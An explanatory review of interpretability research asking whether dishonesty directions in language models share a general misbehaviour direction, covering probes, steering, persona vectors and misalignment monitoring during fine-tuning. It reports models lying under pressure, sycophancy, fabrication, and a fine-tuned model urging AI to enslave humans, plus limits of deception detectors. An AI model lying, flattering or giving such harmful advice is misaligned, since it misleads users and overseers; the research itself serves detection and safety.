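# Are dishonesty directions in language models part of a general misbehaviour direction?

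## What it means for a lying direction to be part of a wider one

A dishonesty direction is a pattern in a large language model's internal activity that separates its lies from its honest answers. Researchers use such patterns to detect lies as a model writes, and to make a model more honest by changing its internal activity. They have found similar patterns for cruelty, toxic language and "evil" characters, and some results suggest that many kinds of bad conduct depend on a single general misbehaviour direction. If a dishonesty direction partly reflects this general one, a lie detector may respond to villainous text that contains no lie, and an intervention meant only to make a model more honest may also change its other behaviour.

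### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called activations. The main channel for these numbers is the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds its own result to. In Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the residual stream holds 5,120 numbers per token, according to Soligo, Turner and colleagues in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and an activation direction is an arrow in that space along which some property of the model's text or behaviour varies. Researchers call the assumption that such arrows exist, even for properties as abstract as honesty, the linear representation hypothesis. *The Cylindrical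 Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes it as the idea that concepts correspond to linear directions, so that adding a concept's vector can control what the model does.

The simplest way to compute a direction is a difference of means. Researchers collect texts in which the model lies and texts in which it answers honestly, record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract:

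v = (mean activation when lying) − (mean activation when honest)

Reversing the arrow gives the honesty direction. The main alternative is a linear classifier, which researchers call a probe. The usual kind, logistic regression, searches for weights that give lies a high score and honest answers a low one, and these weights also form a direction.

The two recipes can give different arrows from the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose that truth lies along one direction, that a second feature varies in the data independently of truth, and that its direction is not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates the two groups, so its arrow tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the second feature. A difference of means does not tilt, because the second feature averages out. Marks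 and Tegmark tested both kinds of arrow on Llama 2 models by computing them from statements about cities, then shifting the activations along them while the model judged statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer (0.58 and 0.55). An arrow that detects a property well may therefore work poorly for changing it, at least in some models.

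### Steering and ablation

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction v to the model's activation h while the model writes. The researcher replaces h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation means removing the activation's component along a direction. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces h with h − (h·u)u, which changes nothing at right angles to u.

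Soligo and colleagues computed a vector from misaligned and aligned answers. Adding it made an ordinary model give misaligned answers, and projecting it out of a misaligned model restored alignment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering identifies a way to control a behaviour. Steering alone does not show that the model represents honesty along that vector. For that to be true, the vector must also correspond to an internal variable that the model uses in its own computation.

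### What counts as a lie

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intent that the receiver believe it. A false statement is therefore not always a lie. Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so they take its belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pressures it to deceive. Their benchmark first puts the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as writing a press statement. It then asks about the same fact neutrally three times, and adds two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. A clear answer under pressure that contradicts a consistent belief counts as a lie, while evasion and the absence of a stable belief go into separate categories. The researchers build the intent to mislead into the scenarios and do not check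 for it in each answer.

Here too, a lie is an assertion that the model itself represents as false. An error differs because the model's belief is wrong, and a hallucination differs because the model invents a detail without representing it as false. Lying and error also change differently as models grow. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

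Sycophancy, or affirming a user's mistaken beliefs at the expense of accuracy, is a lie only if the model believes a different answer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a dataset designed to meet this condition. They recorded a model's answer to a science question, asked again with a biography of an expert user who prefers a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to agree. The model still may not be lying in these cases, since a switch could reflect deference to someone with a doctorate in the subject. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that cite new evidence for a similar reason, because such prompts may change what the model believes.

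### Emergent misalignment

The idea of a general misbehaviour direction owes much of its appeal to an unexpected result of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report and extend a finding they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As they expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also wrote that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to someone tired of her husband. On selected questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

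Three control models did not show similar behaviour. One had trained on secure code and another on complying with harmful requests. The third had trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Because of this third model, Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters more than their content.

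The insecure-code models were also more willing to deceive. One explanation Betley and colleagues consider is that the same internal features drive many harmful behaviours, so training that strengthens one of these features for code strengthens it everywhere. They support this by citing work on persona vectors (activation directions for character traits) and a "toxic persona" feature found in GPT-4o. The original finding is weaker evidence about lying in particular than it seems, because giving flawed code to someone who asked for help, without mentioning the flaw, is already a kind of concealment, so the training data may have included dishonesty from the start.

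### Three hypotheses

The component hypothesis is that part of a model's internal pattern when it lies is the same as when it is cruel, uses toxic language or advises people to break the law, and part is specific to lying. If so, a correctly computed dishonesty direction would always point partly along the general misbehaviour direction.

The mixed-data hypothesis attributes the overlap to the researchers' examples. On this view, the model has a distinct direction for lying, but the texts meant to differ only in honesty also differ in moral character. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a similar problem in image generation, where an "age" direction computed from text prompts that mostly describe old men also captures gender. For lying, a widely used pair of prompts tells the model to pretend to be "an honest person"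 or "a deceptive person", and in most of a model's training text a deceptive person is a bad one. Similarly, the role lists in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) contrast a cover-up operator and a spin doctor with a whistleblower and an ombudsman.

There is good evidence that such prompts strongly affect the resulting direction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, factual statements, layer and token selection. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive that the prompt sets up, whatever the statement is about. They did not measure whether the probes also detect malice, so the result neither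 confirms nor rules out the mixed-data hypothesis.

Under the separateness hypothesis, lying and other misconduct have different directions, and any overlap is small or accidental. Emergent misalignment does not refute it, because fine-tuning could strengthen two unrelated directions at once.

### Cosine similarity, with a worked example

The most direct way to compare two directions is to measure the angle between them. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle, calculated as the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

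Take a dishonesty direction d and a misbehaviour direction m, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6. Then d splits into a part along m and a part at right angles to it:

d = 0.6m + 0.8r

Here r is a third vector of length 1. The squared lengths of the parts are 0.36 and 0.64, so the two directions share 36% of their squared length. If a researcher steers by 10 along d, the activation also moves by 6 along m. Projecting m out of d leaves 0.8r, which has length 0.8. Steering by 10 along r doesn't move the activation along m, but moves it by 8 along d, so moving it by 10 along d requires steering by 12.5 along r. These figures measure how far the activations move, not how much the model's behaviour changes, which depends on what the later layers do with the moved activations.

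The cosine between two vectors can be far above chance and still reflect a small overlap. Two random vectors in 5,120 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.014 (one divided by the square root of 5,120). *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports four vectors for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, each optimised to make the model write one particular piece of harmful code. The cosines between them ran from 0.217 to 0.374, with a median of 0.272. That median is nearly twenty times the typical random value, but two vectors with that cosine share only about 7% of their squared length. Each of the four vectors still increased harmful answers to questions unrelated to code when the experimenter added it alongside a second vector that suppressed refusals. The cosines alone don't show whether the small shared part caused this increase or whether quite different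 vectors can lead a model to similar conduct.

Comparison with a random baseline can also make small cosines look more meaningful than they are. Ying and colleagues found that their activations had 8,192 dimensions but effectively varied along fewer than 100. Two random vectors confined to 100 dimensions would have a typical cosine near 0.1. Concepts also overlap when there are more of them than dimensions, as the *Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* paper illustrates with three independent concepts that cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions. Conversely, noise along dimensions that hardly vary can lower the cosine and hide a real alignment, so Ying and colleagues prefer a version that weights each dimension by how much the data vary along it. Even a high cosine between d and m fits the component hypothesis and the mixed-data hypothesis equally well.

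### Detecting one behaviour with the other's direction

Another test uses the dishonesty direction to score toxic and harmless texts in which nobody lies, or the misbehaviour direction to score lies and honest answers. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A result well below 0.5 means that the direction does distinguish the two groups, but tends to score the negative cases higher.

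A high score shows that the two kinds of text share something along that direction, but it may be something other than dishonesty or misbehaviour. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier findings that deception probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. A villain's monologue is usually fiction, so it could score highly for that reason. A low score doesn't prove that the directions are separate either. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. But a probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood together did well on all of them, so they shared a direction that the narrower training had missed.

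AUROC also averages over every possible alarm threshold, but using a detector requires choosing one. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

### Steering with one direction and measuring the other behaviour

Researchers can add the dishonesty direction to a model's activations and count cruel or harmful answers, or add the misbehaviour direction and count lies. This test intervenes in the model, so it can reveal effects that comparisons of scores and angles cannot. It needs a control because adding any large vector disturbs a model. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length for this purpose.

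A side effect that passes this control still does not establish a shared direction. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and looked for features of two small models that each tracked one property. Most features did so by the standard correlational measures, but steering with a feature often changed several properties at once. The mixing can happen in later layers, after the push. Similarly, a model steered into playing a villain may lie because villains lie, even if the steering vector has no dishonesty component. It helps to steer with d and m separately and compare the results. Their overlap is symmetric, so if m produces many lies and an equally strong push along d produces no cruelty, the overlap cannot be the whole explanation.

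### Removing the shared part

The remaining test is to compute r, the part of the dishonesty direction at right angles to m, and check whether r still detects lies and still changes honesty when used for steering. If r does both without changing cruelty, part of the dishonesty direction is specific to lying. If steering with r no longer changes honesty, this particular dishonesty vector's effect on honesty came from the part it shares with m.

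If one vector loses its effect, that is weaker evidence about lying as a whole, because a model may encode deception in many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that encodes deception, projected it out and searched again. They found about 20 such directions in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in larger ones. For the same reason, a probe that still detects lies after m is removed may have found another copy of what the researcher deleted. Ying and colleagues removed directions in a more careful order. They started with those that separated truth from falsehood in every type of statement, then looked for what remained in each type. The remaining directions worked well on their own type but performed close to chance on the others. One model can therefore have both general and specific directions, and the component hypothesis does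 not require all of lying to be shared.

When applied to a single fixed dishonesty direction, none of these tests can distinguish a true component from an overlap created by contrast data that mix lying with villainy. That requires new data that separate the two, such as white lies that spare someone's feelings and cruel speakers who tell the truth. If the overlap with m then falls to chance, the old prompts had created it, and if it persists, the component hypothesis gains support. The choice of prompts can have an effect this large. Natarajan and colleagues tested directions on lies that a model tells under pressure about facts it knows. The "deceptive person" pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, and a pair written about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697, though they picked that pair after seeing the scores.

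## Persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination

A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a character trait and when it doesn't. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and researchers now routinely use it to inspect and steer models. Of the traits they study, evil, sycophancy and hallucination matter most for safety. The evil vector is an obvious candidate for a general misbehaviour direction. But for all three traits, the prompts that produce the trait also differ in honesty from those that don't, so the vectors may overlap with dishonesty directions for that reason alone.

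### How researchers make a persona vector

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, applied the method to two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method starts from a short description of the trait and five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that a model reads before a conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it to do the opposite. The model then answers 20 questions, chosen to bring out the trait, under each of the ten prompts, giving 200 responses.

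A second model acts as a judge and scores each response from 0 to 100. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) keeps a response only if it scores above 50 for both the intended persona and coherence. This excludes gibberish and answers that ignored the instruction from the averages. In the paper's example of an evil response, someone asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, and the model recommends keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty.

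The last step averages the activations over the tokens of each response, then subtracts the mean for responses to the opposing prompts from the mean for responses to the trait prompts. The result includes any feature that changes with the trait, such as tone, format or honesty. The method gives one vector for every layer, and researchers choose a layer where steering works well. Following Chen and colleagues, Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen at layer 20 for evil and sycophancy and at layer 16 for hallucination. They tested the vectors on 20 new questions.

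### How honesty enters the definitions

The table gives the working definition of each trait and one of its five prompt pairs, as Izawa and colleagues print them. They took the prompts from the files that Chen and colleagues released.

| Trait | Working definition | Prompt for the trait | Opposing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans", including by "using deception and cruelty as tools" | "Use deception and cruelty as tools in your responses." | "Be honest and kind in your responses." |
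| Sycophancy | "telling users what they want to hear", even at the cost of factual accuracy | "Agree with their opinions and tell them what they want to hear" | "Prioritize accuracy and honesty in your responses" |
| Hallucination | trying to "fabricate facts or details in order to appear more knowledgeable, confident, or authoritative" | "make up a plausible answer rather than admitting uncertainty" | "Never fabricate information or pretend to know facts that you don't." |

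For evil, only one of the five pairs explicitly contrasts deception with honesty, though another tells the model to manipulate people. If honesty changed only in the explicit pair, averaging would reduce its contribution to a fifth. But the judge is also told to count suggestions to use deception as a sign of evil, so a filter based on its scores favours deceptive answers under all five pairs.

These answers can involve deception without the model lying. In one example from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, a character who learns about a found wallet gives the evil advice to keep the money and invent a story about finding it. The character recommends a lie but appears to mean the advice. An evil vector could therefore reflect deception as a subject, or a willingness to help with it, without reflecting what happens inside a model when it lies.

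The hallucination trait is closer to bluffing than to error, because it describes a model that doesn't know the answer and responds as if it did. The invented detail may not strictly be a lie, but the confident tone misrepresents what the model knows. When a model makes an ordinary mistake with no internal sign of uncertainty, its activations might not shift along this vector at all. The judge is given only the text, so it can't distinguish a bluff from a sincere mistake, or sycophantic agreement from sincere agreement.

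These definitions weaken any claim that the three traits share a general direction for bad character. If the vectors have large positive cosine similarities, the shared part may be the dishonesty that the prompts put into each of them. The evil vector could then resemble a lying direction even if lying is unrelated to malice. An evil vector made from cruel but truthful characters would avoid this problem, provided that the judge did not count deceit as evidence of evil.

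The opposing prompts add another source of overlap. For every trait, they begin by telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, so each persona vector is roughly "the trait minus the helpful assistant". Suppose that the mean activations for evil, hallucinating and helpful responses, e, h and n, are all at right angles to one another and have the same length L. Then

(e − n)·(h − n) = n·n = L²

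and each difference has length √2 L, so the cosine between the two persona vectors is L²/2L² = 0.5. In this example, evil and hallucination have nothing in common except that neither is the helpful assistant. Real vectors will depart from this figure because the rest of the opposing prompt changes with the trait. For humour, it asks the model to be serious. Humour is still a useful control: if the evil vector is as close to humour as it is to hallucination, their common part is probably a departure from the model's usual manner.

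### The features that make up each vector

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared persona vectors with many smaller, labelled directions. These came from a crosscoder, a network that learns to rebuild the activations of two models from one list of features, using only a few hundred at a time. Each feature has a direction in each model it represents and an automatically generated description of the kind of text that activates it. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of matching tokens. They then made the three persona vectors in Llama and compared each with all 131,072 features.

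No single feature closely matched a whole vector. The highest cosine was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination, which correspond to about 14%, 13% and 7% of the vector's squared length. These values are well above chance if the activations use all of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, because the best match among as many random directions as there are features would then have a cosine of about 0.07.

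The labels of the closest features show how mixed the vectors are:

- **Evil:** torture and sadistic behaviour (0.354), manipulation and exploitation (0.305), prompts that try to bypass a model's safety measures (0.268), and fraud and other illegal activity (0.264).
- **Hallucination:** formal or technical writing (0.259), corporate or legal language (0.258), numbered lists (0.255), and satirical news about fictional events (0.242).
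- **Sycophancy:** emotional first-person language associated with narcissism (0.380), sarcasm with exaggerated claims (0.264), and informal blog writing (0.240).

If the ten features closest to the evil vector were at right angles to one another, they would account for about 73% of the vector's squared length. Features for torture, violence and sexual coercion probably overlap, so the true share is likely smaller.

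The evil vector is related to deception mainly through manipulation and fraud. Deception is less visible in the hallucination vector, where none of the ten closest features has a label that mentions lying. Most of the labels describe the look of authoritative text, which is unsurprising because one of the trait prompts includes an instruction to sound authoritative. A detector based on this vector might therefore respond to a well-formatted legal summary even if every statement in it is true.

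One feature, for elaborate, theatrical prose with introspective monologues, is in the top ten for both evil (cosine 0.267) and hallucination (cosine 0.201). Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest it may be a general feature for role-play or for adopting a persona. Other labels fit that reading, including boundaries between speakers in role-play on the evil list, creative writing on the hallucination list, and replies in which an AI agrees to play a role on the sycophancy list. All three vectors come from telling a model to act as someone else, so it would not be surprising if they shared an element of acting. That would be a poor reason to call what they share misbehaviour.

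We can infer little from the theatrical feature about the angle between the evil and hallucination vectors. The feature contributes 0.267 × 0.201, or about 0.05, to their cosine. The rest depends on the parts of the two vectors at right angles to the feature, so the total could be anywhere from −0.89 to almost 1.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the features to rebuild each persona vector in the other model. They took the shared features closest to the Llama vector and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, weighting each by its cosine similarity. Steering Qwen with the rebuilt hallucination vector made it invent Nobel Prize winners, as Llama had done. With the evil vector, Llama's answers became dark and nihilistic, while Qwen's became manipulative and predatory. These are only examples, without error rates, but they suggest that an "evil" vector can produce mostly gloom in one model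 and something closer to deceit in another.

### Style and the attention heads that carry it

Izawa and colleagues looked for the attention heads that produce these vectors. Attention heads move information between tokens, and each layer has several working in parallel. For each head, the researchers calculated its contribution to the persona vector and took the dot product of that contribution with the vector for the whole attention layer's output. A high dot product means that the head contributes strongly to the persona's direction.

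Izawa and colleagues tested six personas: evil, sycophancy, hallucination and three unrelated to safety, namely humorous, passionate and "loser" (a chronically defeatist character). In Qwen, the same three heads in layer 20 scored highly for every persona, as did three heads in layer 14 of Llama. Steering through any one of the three heads increased the traits. When the researchers instead told Qwen to adopt a persona and set the outputs of the high-scoring heads in three layers to zero, the trait scores fell sharply. Removing random heads had no such effect. Coherence and general knowledge stayed stable, so the researchers call the high-scoring heads style modulation heads.

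This common machinery is weak evidence for a general misbehaviour direction, because humour and enthusiasm use it too. Traits that share a head can also have different directions. Each head in Qwen can write along at most 128 dimensions, so three heads together can write along at most 384 of the model's 3,584. That is enough for many distinct traits, although the typical cosine between unrelated vectors rises to about 0.05 in this smaller space.

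Steering also affects the style of the text. When Izawa and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human ratings, they noticed that incoherent responses often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks. This was especially common for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas, and less so for evil and hallucination. They suspect that strong steering towards some traits also makes the text more emotionally intense. Some of what a sycophancy vector adds may therefore be excitement, which doesn't necessarily involve saying false things.

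Their results suggest that the harmful traits involve more than style. They compared steering at several places in the model, using the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. Steering only the three heads worked best in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were strengthening evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For hallucination, steering the heads reached a score of 38.5, compared with 56.3 for steering the residual stream just after the attention layer. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful responses depend on wider circuits, which partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and following instructions. This distinguishes the harmful traits from the harmless ones, but it doesn't establish that the harmful traits use the same wider circuits as each other. In Qwen, steering worked best at layer 19 for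 hallucination and at layer 20 for the other personas.

### When the vectors form

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the evil direction forms long before safety training. This matters because, if safety training created the direction, a link between evil and lying might only reflect what that training penalises. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish snapshots from its pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. A model at this stage can't follow system prompts, so they gave it a description of a malicious or kind character called Alex and an unfinished sentence about what Alex would do. They also changed the set of traits to evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

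Persona vectors became usable within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens. They may form earlier, since the method only works on a model that can already write coherently. Evil was among the first to appear, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Random vectors of the same size and vectors made from the same responses with shuffled labels had almost no effect on trait scores. The persona vectors changed those scores three to ten times as much.

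The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they could steer the finished chat model. On a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors from before the last part of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version. But both models had an evil direction before anyone trained them to refuse harmful requests. They may have learned it from stories and arguments in which malicious people also lie, which would be a plausible origin for the link that the component hypothesis proposes. The study did not include a vector for lying, so it can't show whether that link forms at the same time as the evil direction.

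Impoliteness is a useful contrast because its prompts describe a rude but candid character, who dismisses pleasantries as dishonest and says exactly what he thinks. Moskvoretskii and colleagues plotted the vectors in two dimensions, found that evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during training, and suggest that the two representations may be intertwined. Sycophancy, whose opposing character prides himself on intellectual honesty, stayed near its starting point. This hints that evil has a hostile element unrelated to deceit. The evidence is slight, since two dimensions can show only part of the geometry and vectors can move in parallel while pointing in quite different directions.

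### Several versions of evil

The evil vector also depends on the kind of text researchers use to make it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues made three versions for the same model, from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories, and the cosines between them were all below 0.5. Changing the model that did the scoring made much less difference, with cosines of at least 0.93 between vectors for the same format. Each version still increased evil answers in the other formats, though the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant.

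They then sorted the evil answers into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a wounded ego, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end was the most common with every vector. Steering OLMo with the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism, while the description vector produced more wounded ego. In the responses used to make the vectors, sadism became more common early in pretraining. The human check on these labels was small and included only two real cases of wounded ego, so the finer differences are uncertain.

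How much an "evil" vector overlaps with dishonesty can depend on the mix of evil behaviour used to make it. Someone who harms others to achieve a goal often has a reason to deceive them, while a sadist can be open about wanting to hurt people. Two researchers could therefore make an "evil" vector from the same model and find different amounts of overlap, without either having made a mistake.

The variation also changes what counts as a large cosine. Suppose half of each vector's squared length comes from its trait and half from its format, and the parts from different formats are unrelated. Two evil vectors from different formats would then have a cosine of 0.5. If an evil vector and a lying vector from different formats had a cosine of 0.3, their trait parts would have a cosine of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If both vectors came from the same format, the shared format part would raise their cosine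 and make the traits look more similar than they are.

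## Where honesty sits among other trait directions

The persona vectors covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination but not honesty, which appeared only in the prompts. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) computed an honesty direction in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with directions for six other traits: harmlessness, helpfulness, corrigibility (accepting human correction), sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. In every model, the directions for desirable traits on average overlap with one another and oppose those for undesirable traits. A general misbehaviour direction would produce this pattern, but so would the wording of the prompts or the way people write about character.

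### Seven directions in four models

For each trait, Nghiem and colleagues wrote five system prompts that embody it and five that contradict it. They paired every prompt with the same 30 questions, such as whether to put all your savings into cryptocurrency and whether it is ever okay to lie. They recorded the activation at the last token of the input, just before the model started its answer. They subtracted the mean activation of the 150 contradicting cases from that of the 150 embodying cases and scaled the result to length 1.

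This honesty direction comes from activations recorded before the model has told any lie, whereas a persona vector comes from the answers. The honesty direction reflects the model's state after it reads an instruction about honesty, whether or not it then follows that instruction.

How well the directions control behaviour also differs between models. Nghiem and colleagues steered each model with them and had another model compare the answers blind, on a scale where 0.5 means no consistent effect. Averaged over the seven traits, the score was 0.69 in Llama, 0.63 in Gemma, 0.56 in Qwen and 0.52 in Mistral, where the confidence interval included 0.5.

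The table gives the average cosine similarities within and between the two groups of traits. The desirable traits are honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility, and the undesirable ones are sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence.

| Model | Among desirable traits | Among undesirable traits | Between the two groups | Largest single cosine, by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.371 | 0.294 | −0.381 | −0.582 |
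| Mistral 7B | 0.384 | 0.207 | −0.336 | 0.640 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.244 | 0.007 | −0.202 | −0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.381 | 0.367 | −0.454 | −0.663 |

These averages also show whether the individual pairs have the expected signs. If they all do, the average size of the 21 cosines equals the weighted average of the three middle columns with the minus signs dropped. The two figures match in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, so in those models honesty has a positive cosine with each desirable trait and a negative one with each undesirable trait, apart from any pair very close to zero. In Qwen the average size is 0.236 but the weighted average is 0.186, so some pairs have the opposite sign.

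Much of the honesty direction could still be specific to honesty. Even in Gemma, where the pattern is strongest, no cosine is larger than 0.663, so the honesty direction shares at most 44% of its squared length with any one other trait direction. In Qwen the limit is 25%. The honesty direction could share more with a combination of the other six.

Qwen is also the hardest model to reconcile with a single misbehaviour direction, because the directions for its three undesirable traits barely overlap on average. Confidence is an odd trait to count as undesirable in any model, since a confident speaker may be doing nothing wrong.

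Some of the overlap comes from the prompts. One prompt that contradicts power-seeking tells the model that it is "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", so power-seeking and corrigibility are opposites partly by design. When Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 prompts, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the old ones. The exact wording therefore matters little, but the paraphrases kept the same contrasts, so we can't tell from them whether those contrasts mix several traits.

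### Honesty readings during fine-tuning

Nghiem and colleagues next tracked the seven directions while they fine-tuned the models. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations and measured how far the average had moved along each direction. The main analysis used four datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mostly benign mixture with some compliance with harmful requests, and ordinary maths problems as a control. They fine-tuned each of the four models three times on each dataset, for a total of 48 runs.

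The first principal component, which is the combination of readings that varies most across the runs, explained 78.6% of the variation. Its weights were 0.602 for harmlessness, 0.521 for helpfulness, 0.303 for honesty, 0.206 for corrigibility, −0.305 for both power-seeking and confidence, and about −0.21 for sycophancy. Fine-tuning moved the models towards the negative end of this component, so the desirable readings fell together while the undesirable ones rose. Honesty fell about half as much as harmlessness.

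The honesty reading could have fallen as far as it did simply because the honesty direction overlaps with the harmlessness and helpfulness directions, without any change in the part that is specific to honesty. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations one unit away from harmlessness, one unit away from helpfulness, and along nothing else. The average cosine among desirable traits across the four models is about 0.345, so the harmlessness reading would fall by 1.345 and the honesty reading by 0.69, about half as much. This estimate is rough because honesty's own cosines may differ from the average.

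The overlap between the seven directions explains only part of the joint movement, and a real tendency to shift in one direction accounts for the rest. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the real shifts with random ones of the same size, in 95% of trials the first component explained at most 54.5% of the variation. After they corrected the readings for the overlap, the first component still explained 56.9% across the four models together and at least 67% within each one.

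Harmless training can also cause the shift. In Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on maths moved the readings in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, though less far, so the honesty reading fell there too. Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on stories that endorse reckless sport, and separately on safety-conscious stories written for the same prompts. Models trained on the reckless stories gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for those trained on the safe ones. Yet the safe stories moved Llama's readings 72% as far as the reckless ones did, and Qwen's 65% as far, so a model's readings can shift a long way while it still behaves well.

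The readings are still useful for detecting emergent misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues trained a detector on the seven readings and tested it on snapshots from held-out fine-tuning datasets. They counted a snapshot as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The detector missed 1.8% of dangerous snapshots and falsely flagged 2.0% of safe ones. Detection using seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous snapshots. Detection using an evil persona vector missed 3.7% but falsely flagged 25.5% of safe snapshots.

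The detector missed only 2.8% of the dangerous snapshots when it used the honesty reading alone. This doesn't mean honesty is the source of emergent misalignment, because traits that change together can often substitute for one another in a detector. When the researchers removed one trait at a time from the full set, honesty was the most important trait in Mistral but ranked sixth of seven in both Llama and Qwen.

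The misalignment score doesn't measure lying either. The closest check on behaviour used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. In runs on three datasets, including insecure code and medical advice, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points in Mistral but rose by 1 point in Qwen, while 37% of Mistral's answers and 10% of Qwen's became misaligned. TruthfulQA measures accuracy, so even a large fall could reflect new errors rather than lies. Nghiem and colleagues say the seven directions work as a joint coordinate system, not as clean probes for separate behaviours.

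### An evil vector that suppresses misalignment

If readings for many traits move together, a single good-to-bad direction might control them all. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues propose such a direction, the semantic valence vector, in *Intrinsic Guardrails* (ICML 2026). They mapped directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy and for established personality scales, including the Big Five and the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). The arrangement of these directions changed very little when fine-tuning made a model misaligned, and vectors from the original model also worked in the fine-tuned versions.

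The vectors had the opposite effect from what their names suggest. Ablating either the evil vector or the semantic valence vector raised the misalignment rate above 40%, while amplifying either one lowered it below 3%. The abstract gives no sign convention or mechanism that would explain the reversal.

A flipped sign in the "evil" vector would not be enough to explain the ablation result, because ablating a vector has the same effect whatever its sign. If the vector actually pointed from evil to good, adding it would make the model better behaved, but ablating it would give the same result as before.

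Both results would follow if the fine-tuned model's activation still had a negative component along a vector that points towards evil, since the origin of the activation space need not be morally neutral. Suppose the component is −5. Ablation sets it to 0, which moves the model 5 units towards evil. If amplifying means doubling the existing component, it becomes −10, which moves the model 5 units away from evil.

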